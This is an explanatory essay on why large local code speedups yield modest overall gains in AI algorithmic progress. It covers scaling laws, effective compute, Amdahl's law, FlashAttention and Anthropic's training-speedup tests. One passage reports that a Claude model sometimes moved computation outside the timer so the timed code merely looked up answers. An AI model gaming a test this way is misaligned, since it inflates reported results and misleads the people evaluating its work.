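# Why large local speedups add up to modest overall gains in AI algorithmic progress

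## What algorithmic progress means and how it is measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the reduction over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If training a model of a certain quality took 1,000 units of computation last year, and training an equally good one takes 400 this year, methods have improved by a factor of 2.5, regardless of any changes in hardware. Forecasters use this number, along with growth in hardware and spending, to project future progress in AI. It is hard to measure, partly because improving one part of a large system does not necessarily improve the whole by the same amount.

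A programmer can sometimes make a single piece of code much faster. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, by John Wentworth, describes a routine in a widely used software library that counted how often each French word appeared opposite each English word in translated sentences. Reordering its loops and storing the counts more compactly cut the work from about 90 trillion operations to about 10 million, a factor of nine million. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an AI agent that writes and tests code, found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication inside Gemini, the company's language model. That operation ran 23% faster, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1%.

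The factor of nine million and the 23% are both local speedups, which measure how much faster one component or one narrow task runs after a change. The overall speedup measures how much faster or cheaper the whole process becomes. For Gemini, it was a factor of about 1.01.

### What a training run costs

A language model learns during training, which repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first phase, pre-training, that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, followed by post-training, which refines the model for particular uses. Inference happens afterwards, each time someone asks the finished model a question.

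Both stages use compute, or computing resources, and so do researchers' experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes these three uses. The distinction matters because reducing the compute needed for one does not necessarily reduce the compute needed for another. Most estimates of algorithmic progress concern training.

The usual unit for training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use a standard rule of thumb for the total,

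C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words in the training text. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out the corrections. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by early 2026, and Bengio and colleagues put the computing bill for a run at the frontier at about $500 million.

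How long a run takes depends on the speed of the hardware as well as the number of FLOPs. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. Real runs achieve only a fraction of the peak, called their utilisation. At 40% utilisation the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so training the one-billion-parameter model takes 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours, of wall-clock (elapsed) time. At $3 an hour, the run costs $250. If an engineer raises utilisation to 50%, the run takes 67 hours and costs $200, a fifth less on both counts. The FLOP count stays the same, so a definition of algorithmic progress that counts FLOPs would register no progress.

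Low utilisation is common because a chip's headline speed applies to matrix multiplication, and training also involves many other operations. According to *FastFold* (2022), matrix multiplication took only 14.7% of the time when training AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, on one type of Nvidia chip. Another 55.7% went on steps such as normalising rows of numbers, which involve little arithmetic but which the standard software handled badly. The multiplications themselves can also be made faster. *CUDA-L2* (2025) presents an AI system that rewrote them for the same type of chip, making them 11% faster than Nvidia's own self-tuning library and 22% faster than a common default. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists FlashAttention, a method that speeds up a central step of language models, among the advances that save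 time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

An algorithm can also perform better when measured in FLOPs than in seconds. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proposes algorithms for estimating a neural network's average output. They generally compare less well with random sampling, the standard method, in seconds than in FLOPs, largely because a small fraction of their operations run as slow Python code and take up most of the time.

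A figure for efficiency gains is meaningful only if it specifies what was reduced. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do research, scores FLOPs, training time, memory and inference delay as separate targets, each subject to the same minimum quality. All the searches start from the same small language model. With Claude Opus 5 doing the research, the best search for fewer FLOPs per token cut them 4.6-fold, while the best search for a shorter training time cut it 2.9-fold, from 600 seconds to 210, though different research systems produced these two results.

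### Loss and the scaling law

The definition also requires a fixed level of performance, which for language models is usually measured by validation loss. Developers hold some text back from training and check how well the model predicts it. At each position, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens (e³ ≈ 20), and a loss of 2 to choosing among about seven.

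Loss falls as training compute grows, and it does so regularly enough that a short formula, a scaling law, describes the curve:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because it comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is a power law that shrinks towards zero as compute rises. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and fitted this curve with E set at 1.9. They found A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. With those values, a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOPs reaches a loss of about 4.7, and one of 10¹⁷ reaches about 4.2. Ten times the compute removes only 19% of the loss above E, and removing half of it would take about 1,700 times the compute.

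A fuller version of the law separates the size of the model from the amount of data, and it is the one from which Ho and colleagues start:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constants here differ from those in the shorter formula. With the values that Gundlach and colleagues take from Chinchilla, a 2022 scaling law, the model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens should reach a loss of about 2.58. Of that, 1.69 is irreducible, 0.35 comes from the model's limited size and 0.54 from the limited data. A developer who spends the same compute on a badly chosen mix of model size and data gets a higher loss, so the shorter formula describes only runs that split their compute well.

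### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an old method needs 10²¹ FLOPs to reach a loss of 2.5 and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 5, because the old method needs five times as much compute to match it. On a chart of loss against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the new method's curve is a factor of five to the left of the old one at that loss. If the whole curve is shifted by that factor, the new method with 10²¹ FLOPs reaches a loss that the old method would need 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs to reach.

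Progress is measured along the compute axis rather than the loss axis because the same drop in loss takes very different increases in compute at different points on the curve. With the Chinchilla constants, going from a loss of 3.0 to 2.9 takes about 1.7 times the compute, and going from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about six times.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the measurement as a procedure for techniques that developers add after the initial training:

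1. Measure the performance of a model that used training compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance with the technique, at the same C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would bring a model without the technique up to the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Both models have to use their compute as well as possible. Otherwise, poor tuning of the old method makes the new one look better than it is.

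The result covers only training compute. One technique that Davidson and colleagues examined uses a second model to rate 100 candidate answers and submits the best. On a mathematics benchmark, it improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold would, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce.

Measuring a gain also requires a reference algorithm, the older method that supplies the starting curve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the gain between two named methods as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. The gain can therefore vary with the size of the training run. It also depends on which old method is chosen and on details of how that method was run. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that the compute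 needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. They note that the figure would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's creators had trained it for only 62 passes through the data.

### Effective compute and annual rates

A training run's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by its compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference algorithm. A run of 10²¹ FLOPs with a gain of 5 has an effective compute of 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. When the compute needed for a fixed result halves, the effective compute for a given budget doubles, so the "halving times" in some papers and the "doubling times" in others are the same quantity.

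Other papers give an annual rate. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, the halving time in months is

12 × ln 2 / ln r.

For r = 3 that is 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months.

| Improvement per year | Halving time | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 7.6× |
| 2× | 12 months | 32× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 243× |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 7,776× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 100,000× |

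Seemingly modest differences in the estimated annual rate of progress compound into very large differences in total progress. Bengio and colleagues give a range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, which over five years compounds to a total gain of between 32 and nearly 8,000 times. Wide ranges are normal in this literature. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), estimated that effective compute for image recognition doubled about every nine months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25 months. That is equivalent to growth of 2.5 times a year, with an interval from 1.4 to 10.

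Effective compute appeals to forecasters because it combines several sources of progress into one number. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies better hardware (1.5 times a year), higher spending (2.5) and better algorithms (3) to get growth of about 11 times a year, which it rounds down to 10. The rounding is conservative, but the factor of 3 for algorithms is higher than the central estimates of the two image-recognition papers it is based on. Those convert to about 2.5 times a year for Erdil and Besiroglu and 1.7 for Hernandez and Brown, and using 1.7 would lower the product to a little over 6. *From AGI to ASI* also mentions a newer estimate of 6 times a year for modern models, which would raise the product above 22.

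A single number also leaves out some distinctions. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, relies on effective compute but acknowledges that the concept ignores the difference between work that many chips can share and work that has to happen in sequence. The concept also treats reducing the compute needed for an existing capability as equivalent to reaching a new one. This difference matters for distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, pointed out in a February 2026 newsletter that distillation can sharply reduce the compute needed for a level that some model has already reached, without letting developers reach a higher level with the same amount of compute as before.

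### Two ways to reach a total

Researchers can estimate total algorithmic progress over a decade by measuring individual improvements and combining the results. They often measure each improvement by ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one component to see how much it contributed.

The alternative is to collect the performance, training compute and release dates of many finished models, estimate how much of the improvement came from growth in compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. Whole-model estimates can capture improvements that nobody thought to test, but they can also include gains that don't come from algorithms, especially those from better training data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* deliberately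 counts data quality among the gains "often called algorithmic progress", and Ho suspects that data accounts for most of them.

The two approaches have disagreed by orders of magnitude. For 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could trace less than a 100-fold gain to known components in small training runs, while the whole-model estimate they cite from Ho and colleagues is 22,000-fold. Explaining that gap requires understanding why a large local speedup produces a much smaller gain in the whole system, how separate gains combine when they overlap or depend on scale, and which totals are plausible given how real software has changed over the decades.

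## How removing unnecessary computation produces very large speedups

Many programs do far more work than their tasks require. If a programmer removes everything unnecessary and leaves the result unchanged, the gain has a ceiling:

largest possible speedup = work done ÷ work required

If a routine performs 1,000 operations when 10 would be enough, removing the unnecessary ones can make it at most 100 times faster. A very large speedup therefore depends mostly on how wasteful the original code was. Removing waste can make code a million times faster only if all but a millionth of the original computation was waste.

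The word-counting routine in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* was wasteful on that scale. Its purpose was to guess translations. If French sentences containing "cochon" tend to have English counterparts containing "pig", the two words probably mean the same thing. The routine took every French word in turn, paired it with every English word, and then searched every pair of translated sentences for the two together. With 30,000 words in each language and 100,000 sentence pairs, that comes to

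30,000 × 30,000 = 900 million word pairs

900 million × 100,000 = 90 trillion checks

Nearly all of these checks found nothing, because most words don't occur in most sentences. A ten-word sentence and its ten-word translation contain only 100 word pairs between them, so the whole collection contains

100 × 100,000 = 10 million

Wentworth swapped the order of the loops so that the program went through the sentences one at a time and counted only the pairs in each. This cut the number of checks from 90 trillion to 10 million, a factor of nine million. To get the full speedup, Wentworth also had to replace the table of counts, since it would have 900 million entries, almost all of them zero. On a machine that makes 100 million checks a second, the original program would need more than ten days and the new version a tenth of a second.

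The number of sentences cancels out of this ratio, which leaves (vocabulary size ÷ sentence length)², or (30,000 ÷ 10)². With a vocabulary of 3,000 words, the same rewrite would have made the code only 90,000 times faster, though the programmer's idea would have been just as good.

### Where the waste comes from

The choice of programming language is one common source of unnecessary computation. Python interprets each step while the program runs, which slows every step, whereas a compiler for a language such as C translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. Wentworth once spent three days rewriting a simulation of a biochemical reaction in C, which made it about 100 times faster, enough to move it from a supercomputer to a laptop. More recently, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported that an AI model helped to rewrite a software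 service from Python into Rust, another fast language. The service then started about 26 times faster, but that figure doesn't cover its speed after start-up.

Poor use of memory often makes a slow language slower. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache, and it has to wait when the data it needs isn't there. Wentworth timed the multiplication of two matrices (grids of numbers) with 1,000 rows and columns each. Three nested loops in plain Python took 130 to 140 seconds. NumPy, a standard numerical library, took about 40 milliseconds, more than 3,000 times faster. Wentworth credits much of the difference to the library's efficient use of the cache.

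PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) reported similar speedups in a separate timing. On matrices with 1,500 rows and columns, plain C was 237 times faster than Python, and NumPy was 2,992 times faster than Python. The library's better code thus multiplied the speedup from changing the language by about 13.

Programs also repeat work. A database without an index (a sorted guide to where each value is stored) must read the whole table for every lookup. Matching 10,000 orders to 10,000 customers this way can take 100 million comparisons, while an index reduces the job to 10,000 quick lookups. Wentworth says adding an index is probably the most common algorithmic improvement in software engineering, with speedups of thousands of times.

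Other programs waste time computing with zeros. Inverting a matrix with n rows by the general method takes a number of steps proportional to n³. In physical simulations, most of the entries are often zero, and a program that exploits their pattern can make the number of steps roughly proportional to n. For n = 1,000, the potential speedup is a factor of a million, before subtracting any overhead the specialized program adds.

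The largest speedups come from fixing code whose work grows faster than necessary with the size of the input. In "big-O" notation, O(n²) means that doubling the input roughly quadruples the work. Facebook once published an O(n⁴) method for using mutual friends to estimate how close a person is to each of their friends, and Wentworth found a way to do it in O(n²). The speedup is a factor of 500², or 250,000, for someone with 500 friends, and 2,500 for someone with 50.

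Competent programmers can also write slow programs. *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course on fast software, lists properties that programmers value above speed, including correctness, reliability, clarity and ease of maintenance (Leiserson, 2018). Leiserson calls performance "the currency of computing" because programmers can give up speed to gain these other properties. A slow program that its owners can understand and repair may be a sensible choice, and it leaves a large speedup available to anyone who later needs one.

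### From six hours to under a second

Leiserson's example is again matrix multiplication, this time with 4,096 rows and columns. The version of it in FastCode (2024), a set of teaching slides, improves the program one step at a time:

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain over previous step | Total speedup | Share of the machine's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1× | 0.001% |
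| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 9× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 18× | 0.014% |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 6.5× | 118× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3× | 385× | 0.3% |
| Loops run in parallel | 3.04 | 18× | 6,921× | 5.4% |
| Work split into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3× | 16,197× | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9× | 30,272× | 23.5% |

Reordering the loops makes the program 6.5 times faster by changing only the order in which it reads memory. Splitting the matrices into blocks keeps the data in use small enough to fit in the cache. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. The largest gain, 18-fold, comes from using all 18 processor cores, where the earlier versions used one.

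Every version in the table does the same useful arithmetic. Each of the 4,096² entries in the answer needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 137 billion operations. UC Riverside course slides that use the same example give the machine's peak as 836 billion operations a second. A program running at that peak would finish in about 0.16 seconds. The Python version performed 6.5 million useful operations a second, so the largest possible speedup over it is about 128,000-fold.

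"Work" in the ratio has to mean machine time here, because the waste came from idle cores, waiting for memory and Python overhead. Reducing that waste does not lower the FLOP count.

### Why such gains do not repeat

The last program in the table runs at 23.5% of the machine's peak, so the same arithmetic on the same machine can go at most 4.3 times faster. Any sequence of clean-ups has this kind of limit. If a program originally does 128,000 times the work required and the first round of clean-up gains a factor of 30,000, all later rounds together can gain at most a factor of about 4.3.

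Newer hardware doesn't bring back the opportunity for such large speedups either, provided that programmers keep their code suited to it. Slides from an MIT course repeat the exercise on a machine with a peak of 4,608 billion operations a second. A hand-tuned version takes about 0.12 seconds, the best setting of Intel's library takes about 0.06, and the theoretical minimum is 0.03. After the earlier speedups of thousands of times, switching from hand-tuned code to the library gains a factor of two, and improving the library can gain at most another factor of two.

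It would be a mistake to treat a one-time speedup from removing unnecessary computation as an annual rate of progress. If a programmer makes a routine 1,000 times faster this year, that does not show it will become 1,000 times faster again next year, especially since the programmer has already removed most of the unnecessary computation.

### A better method lowers the requirement

Another way to make a program faster is to find a method that needs less work. The textbook method for multiplying two two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications, as Quanta Magazine (2021) explains. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, though it needs more additions. A program can treat a large matrix as a two-by-two arrangement of smaller ones and apply Strassen's method again to multiply those. Doubling the matrix size then multiplies the number of multiplications by seven instead of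 eight, so the total for matrices with n rows and n columns grows as n^2.81 rather than n³.

A matrix with 4,096 rows can be halved 12 times, so Strassen's method can reduce the number of multiplications by at most a factor of (8/7)¹², or about five. This is far less than the factor of 30,000 in the table, which came from approaching a fixed minimum of 137 billion operations. Strassen's method lowers that minimum, so an expert who had already removed all the waste could still use it.

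In practice the gain is smaller than five, because extra additions and less efficient memory use cancel much of the saving. According to a post in *Asymptotically faster matrix-multiplication algorithms*, a discussion on a programmers' forum, such methods need matrices with a few thousand rows to gain more than 10%, and about 10,000 rows to gain more than 20%. A better method can also be much slower if it is poorly coded. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* finds that a simple Python program for Strassen's method is orders of magnitude slower than NumPy.

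In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson and colleagues review where computing speedups will come from once chips stop shrinking. They list "software performance engineering", which covers removing bloat and fitting programs to the hardware, separately from new algorithms. They expect substantial gains from software, algorithms and hardware design, but they call these gains "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and expect diminishing returns.

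Cleaning up code can be hard to distinguish from finding a better method, because a clean-up may also change the order of growth, as Wentworth's rewrite of the word counter did. A useful test is whether the change reduced the least work known to be enough for the job. Wentworth's rewrite did not. The collection contained 10 million word pairs before and after it, and going through them sentence by sentence was an obvious approach that the library's developers had missed. Strassen's method, which uses seven multiplications, was new to everyone and did reduce the work known to be enough. The distinction matters a good deal for forecasts, because a field can keep finding better methods after its code is clean, though nothing guarantees how fast.

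### AI systems that speed up training code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a test that shows how much faster AI code can run when unnecessary computation is removed. It gives a model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it, and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

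Later models went further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, also introduced a harder version of the test, which starts from code that is already optimised. Together with the scores in the earlier card for Mythos Preview, the record runs as follows:

| Model | Standard version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 3× | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | |
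| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.9× | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7× | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6× | 8.4× |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.5× | 14.2× |

The last two rows are the most informative. Starting from cleaner code cut Mythos 5's speedup by a factor of eight and Opus 5's by a factor of five. Anthropic also switched to a neutral prompt, so the starting code may not explain the whole drop, but some drop is expected because cleaner code has a lower ratio of work done to work required. Two models that look equal on the standard version also get different speedups on the harder one. That would make sense if both were near the largest speedup the standard code allows, although nobody has published that limit. A 14-fold speedup is still large for code that someone had already optimised, so that code was evidently not near the minimum amount of work required.

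A second test in the same suite shows diminishing returns to human effort. The task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speedup with eight hours, and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. On that scale, the first eight-hour day makes the kernel 200 times faster, and four more days make it only another 1.5 times faster. Opus 5's best result was a 449-fold speedup.

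A timed test can also show a speedup when the total work has not decreased. In the training-code test, Mythos Preview sometimes moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timer, so the timed code only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded those runs from the scores.

Anthropic warns in a footnote to *When AI builds itself* that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it shouldn't be read as a real-world training speedup. It recommends comparing one model with another, or a model with a person, on the same code. By that comparison the result is impressive, since Mythos Preview achieved 13 times the speedup a skilled person achieves in most of a working day. It doesn't follow that Anthropic can train its next model 52 times faster, or even twice as fast, because engineers have already spent years on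 the code for large runs, and that code is only one part of what determines how long a run takes.

The series seems to have stopped there. Anthropic did not run the test on Claude Mythos 5.1, which is available to the public with extra safeguards as Fable 5.1, because the results no longer matter much to its safety decisions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested that model on a related task, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks.

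For the model after that, public discussion has focused on the overall pace of research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. The 70-fold score measures training speed, so it is compatible with this estimate and does not imply a 70-fold acceleration of AI development.

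### Whether large gains are normal

Wentworth concludes from these stories that simple efficiency improvements, such as a rewrite in C, usually give at least a 10-fold speedup and often a 100-fold one, while improvements in the order of growth, if useful at all, tend to give more than a 1,000-fold speedup. Wentworth therefore argues that the 44-fold gain over AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown measured is "not crazy; it's normal".

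Wentworth introduces several of the listed examples as other places where speedups of 1,000-fold or more turned up, so they were included because of their size. Such a list proves that very large speedups exist but not how common they are, because it leaves out every routine that a programmer examined and could improve by only 15%, or not at all. To estimate a typical gain, someone would have to pick routines without knowing the outcome and record all the results. The matrix timings have the same weakness. PyPy's author wrote that Python is so unsuited to the problem that the comparison "should give very exaggerated results".

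Wentworth doesn't claim much more than this. He warns that the post's stories can't justify high confidence and says he aims to propose a hypothesis. Despite the objection, there is decent evidence for part of that hypothesis, that ordinary software often does far more computation than it needs to, even after many people have used it. The word counter and two other routines that Wentworth sped up more than 1,000-fold all came from scikit-learn, a widely used library, and developers who look for missing database indexes keep finding them.

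A large speedup from removing unnecessary computation is weak evidence of progress. One reader replied to Wentworth that, as they understood the usual view, code has become less efficient on average because faster hardware made inefficiency tolerable. If that is right, programs do more and more work relative to what their tasks require, and large speedups have become easier to find without any improvement in methods.

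Improving an algorithm's order of growth can also produce modest, usable gains. On matrices with thousands of rows, multiplication methods with a lower order of growth produce gains of 10 or 20%. This is an exception to Wentworth's rule that such improvements are either useless or very large, which gives theoretical methods for fast matrix multiplication as an example of useless ones. One exception doesn't refute the claim that modest gains are rare, but it does suggest that small gains are easier to forget than large ones.

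The stories remove one reason to doubt the 44-fold figure, but they don't help anyone tell whether progress was slow or fast. If a single fix can make a program anywhere from 10 to nine million times faster, the stories would have fitted a total of 4-fold or 4,000-fold about equally well. Wentworth also acknowledges that deep learning had no breakthrough in the order of growth over the period, so the total must have come from other kinds of improvement. Many of the stories are about running the same calculation in better code, which would not count toward a measure based on FLOPs.

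A 1,000-fold speedup of this kind is also unlikely in code for training large models. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing for a single run, so they have a strong incentive to remove waste. They can check how much remains by measuring utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. A run at 40% utilisation can become at most 2.5 times faster on the same chips, unless someone finds a way to do less arithmetic.

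## Why a much faster part barely speeds up the whole

Even very wasteful code may not be worth fixing if the program spends little time running it. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, 20 of them in one routine. Making that routine twice as fast cuts it to 10 seconds and the program to 90, for an overall speedup of 100/90, or about 1.11. Making it a million times faster cuts it to almost nothing, but the rest of the program still takes 80 seconds, so the overall speedup is only about 1.25.

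In general, let f be the part's share of the total time before the change, and s its local speedup. The rest of the program still takes 1 − f of the original time, and the improved part now takes f/s. The overall speedup is the old time divided by the new:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero, so the overall speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

| Share before the change | Part 2× faster | Part 100× faster | Part 1,000,000× faster |
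|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005× | 1.01× | 1.01× |
| 5% | 1.03× | 1.05× | 1.05× |
| 20% | 1.11× | 1.25× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.98× | 2.00× |
| 90% | 1.82× | 9.17× | 10.0× |
| 99% | 1.98× | 50.3× | 100× |

Doubling the speed of a part that takes half of a program's running time saves more time than a millionfold speedup of a part that takes a fifth. Speeding up one routine can make the whole program 1,000 times faster only if that routine takes at least 99.9% of the running time.

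Programmers call this rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl of IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued against machines that link many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and this work seemed to have to be done in sequence. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve this overhead but was very unlikely to cut it to a third, and concluded that extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times faster. The paper contains no equations, but the formula gives similar limits: 5 times faster if the overhead falls to 20 of every 100 original units of work, and 7.5 times if it falls to about 13.

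The formula assumes that the parts run one after another. In large training runs, chips often exchange data while they calculate, and faster communication saves no time if the calculation takes longer than the communication. A part's share should therefore include only the time when the rest of the run is waiting for it.

### AlphaEvolve's kernel

Google DeepMind did not report what share of Gemini's training time AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication kernel took, but the 23% local speedup and the 1% cut in training time are enough to infer it. If 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. The whole run saved 1%, so

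f = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 0.053

The kernel therefore took about 5% of the training time, and even a kernel that ran instantly would have sped up training by a factor of only about 1.06. The 5% is a rough estimate. If Google rounded the 1% from a figure between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share could be between 3% and 8%. If "23%" meant a reduction in the kernel's running time, the share would be just over 4%.

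Matrix multiplication usually takes up most of a language model's running time, so a share of 5% may seem low. Presumably most of Gemini's multiplications use other code, but Google has not published a breakdown. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) called the efficiency gains impressive but said Google had given too little information to evaluate them in depth.

A 1% saving is still valuable, since it comes to $5 million on a training run with a $500 million computing bill.

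In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported much larger gains for some of AlphaEvolve's outside users. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up both the training and use of its models of atomic forces about fourfold. Google does not say how efficient the original code was. By Amdahl's law, the improved parts must have taken at least half of the original running time at Klarna and roughly three-quarters at Schrödinger.

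### FlashAttention and the length of the text

Attention is the step in which a transformer compares each token with others in the text to work out which are relevant to it. The standard code wrote the whole table of comparisons to the chip's main memory and then read it back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by processing the table in blocks that fit into the chip's small, fast memory and recalculating some values instead of storing them.

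In one test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, this cut memory traffic from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4. Attention took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7, a local speedup of 5.7, even though the number of FLOPs rose by 13%. The largest local speedup that Dao and colleagues reported for GPT-2 was 7.6. Their results for whole training runs were smaller:

| Model | Text length (tokens) | Earlier code | Time before | Time after | Overall speedup |
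|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 512 | Nvidia's record holder | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 1.15× |
| GPT-2 small | about 1,000 | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days | 1.7× |
| GPT-2 medium | about 1,000 | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days | 1.7× |
| GPT-2 small | about 1,000 | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days | 3.5× |
| GPT-2 medium | about 1,000 | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days | 3.0× |

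For GPT-2, the comparisons with Megatron-LM are more informative. Even without FlashAttention, Megatron-LM was about twice as fast as Hugging Face's code, so the larger speedups over Hugging Face partly reflect a slow starting point. For GPT-2 medium, a 5.7-fold speedup in attention and a 1.7-fold speedup overall imply that attention took a little under half of the training time. That share is approximate because the 5.7 figure comes from a separate test of attention alone.

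Attention's share depends on the length of the text. The model compares each token with up to L others in a text of L tokens, while the rest of the work per token stays the same however long the text is. If attention takes aL units of time per token and everything else takes b, then

attention's share = aL / (aL + b)

Measurements fit the formula well. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes a test on 512 chips in which every training step covered 4 million tokens in total. When the texts became 16 times longer, from 64,000 tokens to 1 million, the main attention calculation took 15.3 times as long. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) reports that when running GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, attention took half the time at 8,000 tokens and more than 90% at hundreds of thousands. By the formula, its share should reach 90% at 72,000 tokens.

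The same improvement to attention is therefore worth more on longer texts. Deng, Fan and Li (2026), in *LazyFlash*, measured local and overall speedups at three lengths. Training alternates between a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters. Their method, LazyFlash, skips blocks of the backward attention calculation that would contribute almost nothing to the corrections. The comparison is with FlashAttention, so the starting code was already good. The last two columns below come from Amdahl's formula:

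| Length (tokens) | Local speedup of backward attention | Overall speedup | Implied share | Limit on overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.77× | 1.20× | 26% | 1.35× |
| 16,000 | 3.97× | 1.36× | 35% | 1.55× |
| 32,000 | 5.72× | 1.66× | 48% | 1.93× |

Amdahl's law also applies within attention. In one LazyFlash test, the backward pass became 2.8 times faster, falling from 1,430 milliseconds to 507. The forward pass still took about 550 milliseconds, so attention as a whole became only 1.85 times faster. The speedup did not reduce quality, since the trained model did slightly better on a long-text benchmark than one trained the ordinary way.

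### Large speedups of small parts

Making one step hundreds of times faster can leave the total time almost unchanged. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) provides faster code for calculating how much credit each action deserves in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its actions. The new code ran 317 times faster than the simple loop that several popular libraries use, but the loop had taken only about 2.2% of each training update, so the update became 1.02 times faster. With a much smaller neural network and more simulations running in parallel, the loop took 10 to 15% of the time, and the overall speedup was between 1.11 and 1.16 times.

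Zehnder also compared the new code with a well-optimised version of the same step. The local speedup was then only 2.36, and the step's share was below 0.1%, so the overall gain was too small to measure.

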